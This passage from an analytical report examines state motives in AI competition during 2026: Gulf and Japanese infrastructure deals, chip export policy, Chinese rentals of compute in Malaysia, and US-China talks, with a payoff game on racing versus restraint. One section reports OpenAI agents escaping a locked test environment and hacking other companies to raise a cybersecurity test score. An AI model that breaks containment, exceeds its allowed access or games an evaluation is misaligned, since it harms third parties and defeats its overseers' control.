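| Power to compel companies | Defense Production Act, threatened against Anthropic | Intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state |
| Chips diverted from paying customers to a military project | None known | None known |

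Ownership is a less useful sign of state influence in China, because the country's intelligence law lets Beijing demand help from a private lab without buying it. The Chinese state also holds small stakes with special rights in units of some technology companies, including ByteDance, though it seems to use them mainly to supervise online content.

The United States looks more militarised in this comparison partly because it publishes its defence budget in detail. Outsiders might not know about a Chinese equivalent of the AI Arsenal. The Arsenal is the closest publicly known programme to the "Manhattan Project-like" one that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, but even at $46 billion it would cost about 6% of what four companies plan to spend in one year.

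## Why do Gulf states and other governments pay for AI infrastructure?

Several governments besides those of the United States and China pay for data centres, chips and power plants, though few expect to build the world's best AI model. Gulf rulers mainly want an industry that can take over from oil. Japan's government wanted lower American tariffs. These projects are *sovereign-scale investment*, which is investment so large that states fund it, guarantee it or remove obstacles to it.

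The headline sums are a poor guide to what these governments will spend. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, equal to about a quarter of its output each year. The White House valued its 2025 economic partnership with Qatar at no less than $1.2 trillion, over five times what Qatar produces in a year. Totals like these usually mix new money with existing plans and purchases that companies might have made anyway. Licences, signed loans and construction are more reliable guides.

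| Project | Announced | Approved or under contract | Built by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt, for about $30 billion | First 0.2 gigawatts due in 2026; progress unclear |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | $667 million in state loans; 84 megawatts with Nvidia, mostly awaiting final agreements | First AMD and Nvidia systems in use |
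| Japan's investment in the United States | $550 billion | $36 billion in the first round, with more loans since | No gas plants yet |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion partnership | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Deal announced only in late November |

### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi's main AI investor is MGX, which the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, also controls G42 and is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. MGX has invested in the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in the American Stargate project. In January 2026 it took 15% of TikTok's new American business, while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept just under 20%. MGX seems to be spreading its bets across a growing industry, and it is willing to have a Chinese partner when Washington approves.

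G42 had to choose more clearly between the United States and China. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Under pressure from the US government, it agreed to remove the equipment and sell the shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 gave up a supplier and some promising investments but got better chips, so its decision could have been purely commercial. The US government's demand is harder to explain commercially, because Microsoft could have sold cloud services to G42 even if it had kept using Huawei equipment.

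The larger bargain came in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first large licence for G42, in November 2025, covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips.

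In July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring approved buyers to get a licence for advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, these buyers are the Emirati government, two Emirati companies and eight large American technology companies, and the arrangement depends on the UAE matching the investment with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* reports that the two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless Washington renews it. Washington can therefore still put pressure on G42 and its neighbours.

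The department's stated reasons had more to do with Iran than with China. It cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Access to chips was partly a reward to a military ally, a security motive that would exist without Chinese competition in AI.

Private interests may have mattered too. Two weeks before Trump's visit, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. The White House has denied any connection with the chips, and the timing alone does not prove one.

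Most of the campus is still only planned. Its first phase, *Stargate UAE*, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% above the first estimate in spring 2025 (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026). The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that it was unclear how far construction had got and that everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper".

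In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In response, officials now want a network of smaller sites, some underground, according to Reuters' sources, although G42 says work is going as planned. Spreading out the chips makes them harder to destroy, but large training runs work best when chips sit close together, and each site needs its own power and cooling.

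The power plants are the most certain part of the programme. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now. State-backed companies have arranged $6.1 billion for a solar and battery project that should supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and $980 million for a gas plant meant for data centres. Other industries could use the electricity from both if demand for AI is lower than expected.

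### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, offer cloud services and develop models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. The Public Investment Fund owns 51%, and the state oil company Aramco acquired the other 49% in November 2026 (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). Humain aims to have three gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than six by 2034.

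Humain's contracts are much smaller. Nvidia originally spoke of up to 500 megawatts over five years. In October 2026 Nvidia and Humain agreed on up to 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Only 14 of those were due to start that year, and the other 70 still needed final agreements. AMD's systems have been serving customers since August. The first phase of Humain's partnership with AMD begins with 25 megawatts and could reach 250, Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026) reports.

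Humain's financing suggests that its owners want a commercially viable company and the power infrastructure for later projects. A state infrastructure fund outlined up to $1.2 billion of non-binding support in January 2026 and later signed loans of up to $667 million. More than half of that will pay for substations, transmission and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt of later projects. The fund's head said commercial viability would guide its use of money. Humain's chief executive wants to rely less on shareholders, and the company says it will find customers before it builds. Its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

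Saudi planners seem to want to sell computing as they sell oil, using cheap energy. They are courting foreign tenants, which a government wouldn't need to do if it wanted computing power mainly for its own security. The business still depends on Washington, whose 2025 licence to Humain covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips and came with security and reporting conditions.

Saudi Aramco's venture fund, Prosperity7, nevertheless joined a 2024 funding round that valued the Chinese developer Z.ai at about $3 billion. Z.ai's value has since multiplied, so the fund has a large paper profit if it kept its shares. Aramco now also co-owns a company that runs on American chips. The two investments make sense as a search for returns, but they would be odd choices for a state that had sided with either the US or China.

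### Japan pays for American power plants

In 2025 Japan's government agreed to commit up to $550 billion to projects in the United States by the end of Trump's term. In return, Trump cut his base tariff on Japanese goods from 25% to 15%. Japanese state lenders provide loans and guarantees, and private banks can lend alongside them.

Japan's first $36 billion of US investment under its agreement with Trump went to an oil export terminal, a factory for industrial diamonds and a gas plant in Ohio. The gas plant, which would generate 9.2 gigawatts, accounted for $33 billion (Wingrove, Nohara and Lucey, in *Japan to invest $36 billion in US projects under agreement with Trump*). Japan has since approved loans for two more giant gas plants, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US* reports that developers expect all three gas plants to power AI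 data centres, and that they would be the largest in American history if they opened today. In September the Japanese trade minister said that AI and chips would feature prominently in the next round (Stan, 2026, in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

Japan's terms are unusual for an investor. The American president chooses the projects, and the American government is expected to own the gas plants. Under the 2025 agreement, the two countries split the cash equally until Japan recovers its money, after which 90% goes to the United States. If Japan refuses to fund a project, Trump can raise tariffs again. Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, wanted safe projects, which makes sense for a lender that gets little of the profit.

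Japan is therefore accepting a worse return than a private investor would demand, mainly to protect its car exports. It would have faced the same tariffs even if China had no AI industry. Japanese companies also gain, since a SoftBank subsidiary is leading the Ohio project. However, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described the projects as a way to build resilient supply chains for minerals, energy and AI, which partly refers to dependence on China.

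This is the clearest case of the infrastructure motive on the American side. The administration wanted the power plants anyway and used tariffs to get another government to finance them. Trump credited "TARIFFS" in his announcement.

### The American AI exports programme

Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the American AI stack directed the Commerce Department to find groups of companies that could sell complete packages abroad. Each package must cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Chinese companies cannot join these groups. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States.

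Companies applying to the American AI Exports Program have to identify their foreign competition in each target market, and a bid is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a "country of concern", currently China (Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*). Successful groups get faster export licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and priority referrals to federal lenders.

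Progress was slow, and the department did not ask for proposals until April 2026, nine months after the order. By July it had received 78, three times what it had expected, and an official called the programme "a race America has to win" (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). On 16 November it approved the first 33 groups, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Officials will list the groups' packages in a catalogue for foreign buyers, so the programme has not yet produced sales.

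Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that officials should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not let it become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. This is a useful distinction, since a loan that persuades a poor country to choose an American supplier over Huawei costs the government money, whereas a faster licence for a sale that Nvidia was about to make costs almost nothing.

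The largest deals have come from talks between governments. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar receive up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Two-thirds are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run, and the rest are for the state company QAI (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). The announcement used "super intelligence", the administration's new official name for AI. It included security conditions and promoted America's trade surplus with Qatar, but didn't mention China.

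### What China offers abroad

Chinese companies can offer other countries data centres, cloud services and models, but not many advanced chips. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai in 2025. The biggest planned project is TikTok's data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará, which would cost more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion). These companies want foreign customers, as their American competitors do, and the projects suggest that the Chinese state is sacrificing little for them.

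China's open-weight models have spread further, partly because a government can run them on its own machines. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme switched from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its model of Southeast Asian languages. A university in Abu Dhabi also built the first version of its K2 Think model on Qwen, even though the UAE's ambassador told an American audience "We are not hedging".

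The Chinese government's own offer is mainly diplomatic. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and promised to share China's experience and products with developing countries. Li spoke three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, but the conference he was addressing takes place every summer, so the timing is weak evidence that he was responding to it. An organisation based in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over standards for little money, but it would not replace the chips that Washington controls.

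American officials have sometimes tried to stop Chinese sales directly. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Ascend chips and DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, apparently because the government did not want to be seen choosing Huawei.

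### Johor

Johor, a Malaysian state, has land, cheap electricity and fast connections to Singapore, the rich city across the strait that restricted new data centres from 2019. Microsoft and several Chinese companies are building there, and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL has an Nvidia-based AI centre. ByteDance announced a 10 billion ringgit ($2.1 billion) AI hub in Malaysia in 2024, including an expansion in Johor. DayOne, which grew out of the Chinese operator GDS, is one of the state's largest data-centre builders. Oracle, an American company, has reportedly rented capacity in Johor to ByteDance.

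A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. A local or American operator bought the servers, and the developer signed a rental contract, often through a subsidiary in Singapore. It then sent its data, trained the model and took it home. In an extreme case reported by the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 4.8 petabytes of data in total, because sending that much over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. They used about 300 servers, or roughly 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight.

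Each party to this arrangement made a normal business decision. The developer got computing power, the landlord got rent and Nvidia got a sale. As far as the published facts show, the arrangement was also legal until Washington required licences for large rentals in November 2026. A contract like the one with 300 servers would probably be about three times the new limit.

The same rule exempts American-owned users, whose suppliers only have to file monthly reports (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026)). This gives Microsoft an advantage over YTL in Johor. The exemption may simply reflect greater trust in American companies, but it helps their business either way. American owners still need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so Oracle could lose a customer too.

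Johor's government is concerned mainly about electricity and water. A state committee rejected about 30% of data-centre applications in its first months in 2024. In late 2025 an official said that Johor would stop approving the types with the highest water consumption, which he said could use up to 50 million litres a day. Malaysia's main utility introduced a separate tariff for data centres in July 2025, which analysts expected to raise their power costs by 10–14%. These conditions apply to both American and Chinese tenants.

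The motives behind some Malaysian rules are less clear. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to re-export American AI chips. In November 2026, shortly before the American rule came out, the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The government may want those figures to plan its grid, to convince Washington that it isn't helping smugglers, or both. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting for countries that tolerate evasion.

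### Bargaining between two suppliers

Host governments can use the US–China rivalry as leverage even if they take no part in it. In 2025 David Sacks argued that refusing to sell American chips to the Gulf would push it towards Huawei, an argument that suited Emirati negotiators. The threat of turning to Huawei was weak at the time. The head of BIS told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The UAE was hoping to buy 500,000 a year from Nvidia.

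The UAE gave up much of its Chinese alternative to American technology before it received most of the chips. It still has money, air bases and spare land near new power plants, all of which Washington wants, and these probably explain its favourable treatment better than any American fear of losing it to China. Malaysia has kept doing business with both sides but has less to offer in return for an exemption. Its data centre operators now need American permission to keep their largest Chinese tenants, though Malaysia can approve new wind farms and tighten water limits on its own.

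## What did the calls to slow AI in 2026 show about motives?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build frontier models asked for a way to slow AI development, and the American and Chinese governments began talks on its risks. Neither government agreed to slow its own developers, but both accepted measures that barely affected their competitive positions, such as a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. This suggests strategic rivalry, but two governments that wanted only safety and revenue could behave the same way.

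### What the companies asked for

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

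The signatories asked for less than many headlines suggested. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were meant for use if a slowdown became necessary. OpenAI backed the statement as a company, but expected the need for a slower pace to come "at some point in the future", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees and their companies gave up very little by signing, so the statement is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice.

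OpenAI did suffer one real setback. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused because its own agents had got out of control, and it did not wait for Chinese labs to pause too.

Amodei went further in September with an essay calling for a slowdown. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take without slowing down. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call.

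Amodei also wanted to hold China back. In July he had warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as Willison reports. Holding China back is compatible with slowing AI, because a country with a longer lead can slow down with less fear of losing it. Both would also suit Anthropic, which would stay near the front while spending less. In August, Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite view on pace. Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

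### How the governments replied

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States could not let China take the lead, Sputnik reports. Xi Jinping talked about safety rather than speed, calling in Shenzhen in November for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had little reason to propose a joint slowdown, since it could preserve the American lead.

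While Trump was publicly dismissing guardrails, his officials were already discussing AI with Chinese officials. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what it calls the two countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden's officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

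Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel when they met in Washington a few days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and says both sides agreed to use Trump's name for AI. The Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

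Neither side explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

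Bessent set out larger aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

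It is unclear how much Bessent's announcement covers. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of the much narrower "major military actions". Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran in February, a single officer would have had less than 90 seconds to check each target. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

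The latest steps apply only to American companies. On 3 December, US officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments may make models safer, but they do not limit how fast the companies can train them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

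### How a security dilemma works

In a *security dilemma*, one state's precautions alarm another. No authority above the United States and China can enforce a promise between them, and neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Each therefore prepares for the worst and sees the other's preparations as a threat. Both may end up poorer and less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. But a model that can find flaws in American software to repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software. An official in Beijing who heard Bessent would have good reason to want Chinese labs to catch up, and their progress would then seem to support his argument.

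The expected speed of AI progress could make this worse. If AI began to improve itself quickly, one state might gain a decisive advantage before its rival could respond. Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes started wars to prevent such a shift in power. They doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme now, because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think evidence of very rapid progress could change this, as could a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

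A security dilemma explains a race between states that fear each other. If one state really wants to dominate the other, its rival's fear is justified and reassurance won't help. American officials make reassurance harder when they call their goal "global dominance", even if they mostly mean market share.

### A game of restraint and racing

A simple game helps show which motives could lead to a race. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for that state.

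| What the states do | Strategic prize | Shared risk | Shared risk, with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4.5 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each | 3.5 each |
| Each state's best choice | Race, whatever the other does | Do what the other does | Race, whatever the other does |

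In the first version, the state that gets ahead wins a strategic prize. If the other state holds back, racing earns 5 and holding back earns 3. If the other state races, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The first version fits AI only if the winner can turn a technical lead into a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues call this a key issue and cite a study from the think tank RAND, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon.

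In the second version, racing increases a risk that both states share, such as losing control of AI. Racing alone now earns 3, less than the 4 each state earns if both restrain, so each wants to restrain if the other does. But restraining alone still earns 0, against 2 if both race, so restraint depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so a state that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely to restrain than to race will still race.

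The third version keeps the shared risk but adds 1.5 to every payoff from racing, to represent the revenue AI companies earn at home. If the rival holds back, racing now earns 4.5 and restraint earns 4. If the rival races, racing earns 3.5 and restraint earns 0. Racing is again better in both cases, so both states race and end up with 3.5 instead of 4, however much they trust each other.

In the third version, neither state gains anything by beating the other. If its rival shows restraint, a state races only for the money. Yet an outside observer would see two states racing and refusing to stop, just as in the first version. Profit alone can therefore turn a situation in which restraint was possible into one that looks like strategic rivalry.

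If the revenue from racing were worth 0.5 instead of 1.5, restraint would still be possible, but each state would need to be more than 83% sure that the other would also hold back, up from 67% without the revenue. If the revenue were worth more than 2, both states would be better off racing together than restraining together, and neither would want an agreement.

If AI became unprofitable, states in the third version could hold back, while states in the first would keep competing for the strategic prize. In the third version, a tax that cut the payoff from racing by more than 0.5 would also make joint restraint possible again, provided that both states imposed it. Washington's voluntary accord contains no such measure, so the administration may value the revenue, the lead or both.

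Trump's press conference on 20 November fits both the first and second versions. He said that super intelligence might be "too super" and needed joint guardrails, which implies a shared risk. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which implies a strategic prize. Beijing can't easily trust Trump to show restraint if he hasn't decided which he believes.

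### What the game leaves out

The AI competition has more players than the two in the game. American labs compete with each other as well as with China, and Axios describes their rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. If one lab slows down alone, its customers can move to another lab in the same city. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, and some of the projects' developers dismissed safety concerns. Each extra player makes restraint harder, because the least cautious one may determine the result for everyone.

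The game also assumes that each state eventually learns what the other did. In practice, a government would need to know whether a foreign data centre was training a new model or running an old one for customers, and its rival would have to let inspectors check. The two governments have not explained how they would monitor even the agreement on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Better algorithms may eventually make inspection less useful, because developers would need fewer specialised chips.

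In the game, each state makes one choice, but Washington was divided over both chip sales and the order on model checks that Trump postponed in May. Trump offered joint guardrails after Republican election losses and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. At the same press conference, he urged towns to accept data centres and said he would not let American companies build them abroad. That pledge is hard to reconcile with his administration's support for the Gulf campuses, but both statements make sense if he wants the investment at home.

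Finally, the players meet only once in the game, while Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. Governments that expect to keep dealing with each other can each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, which makes cheating less attractive. This works only if they can detect cheating quickly, so verification matters more.

### Does the race narrative fulfil itself?

Critics of the race narrative, including Rendall and colleagues, argue that it can create the race it describes. In the second version of the game, two states that would both prefer restraint will race if each thinks the other probably will. Speeches about a Chinese race to AGI can therefore lower Washington's trust below the two-thirds level, even if China isn't racing. American preparations can then do the same to Beijing's trust. Rendall and colleagues add that racing would encourage secrecy, which would make it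 harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who helped to promote the race, have given the same warning. In 2025 they wrote with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

There is limited evidence that the narrative has changed Chinese policy. Beijing's clearest defensive measures, its rules on domestic chips, respond to American export controls rather than to speeches. Those controls grew partly out of the narrative, so it may have affected Chinese policy indirectly. But much of the spending in both countries would probably have happened anyway, because companies expected customers. In the third version of the game, convincing each government that the other was peaceful would change nothing. A campaign against the narrative would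 help most if the main cause of the race is fear rather than revenue.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States would give China the lead if it slowed down alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful version of this argument in 2024. He thought the United States should race to build a large lead, then "cash in" part of it by spending the time on safety when AI became dangerous. He thought the lead would also let it negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

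Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to this plan. China might attack before America reached superintelligence, and Washington would have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without terrible consequences. The plan also relies on an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they doubt the present one does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

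The claim that slowing down would lose America its lead is right for a long pause but much weaker for a short one. The game exaggerates the danger by assuming that a state that slows down alone gets nothing, as if it had stopped permanently. America's lead is six to eight months, so it could pause for a month or two and keep most of it, even if Chinese labs kept going at full speed. A year-long pause would be much riskier, since nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would progress without American models to copy.

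Some safety measures require even less sacrifice than a short pause. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a country that learns how to control one has good reason to share the method. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though the two countries were still competing to build those weapons.
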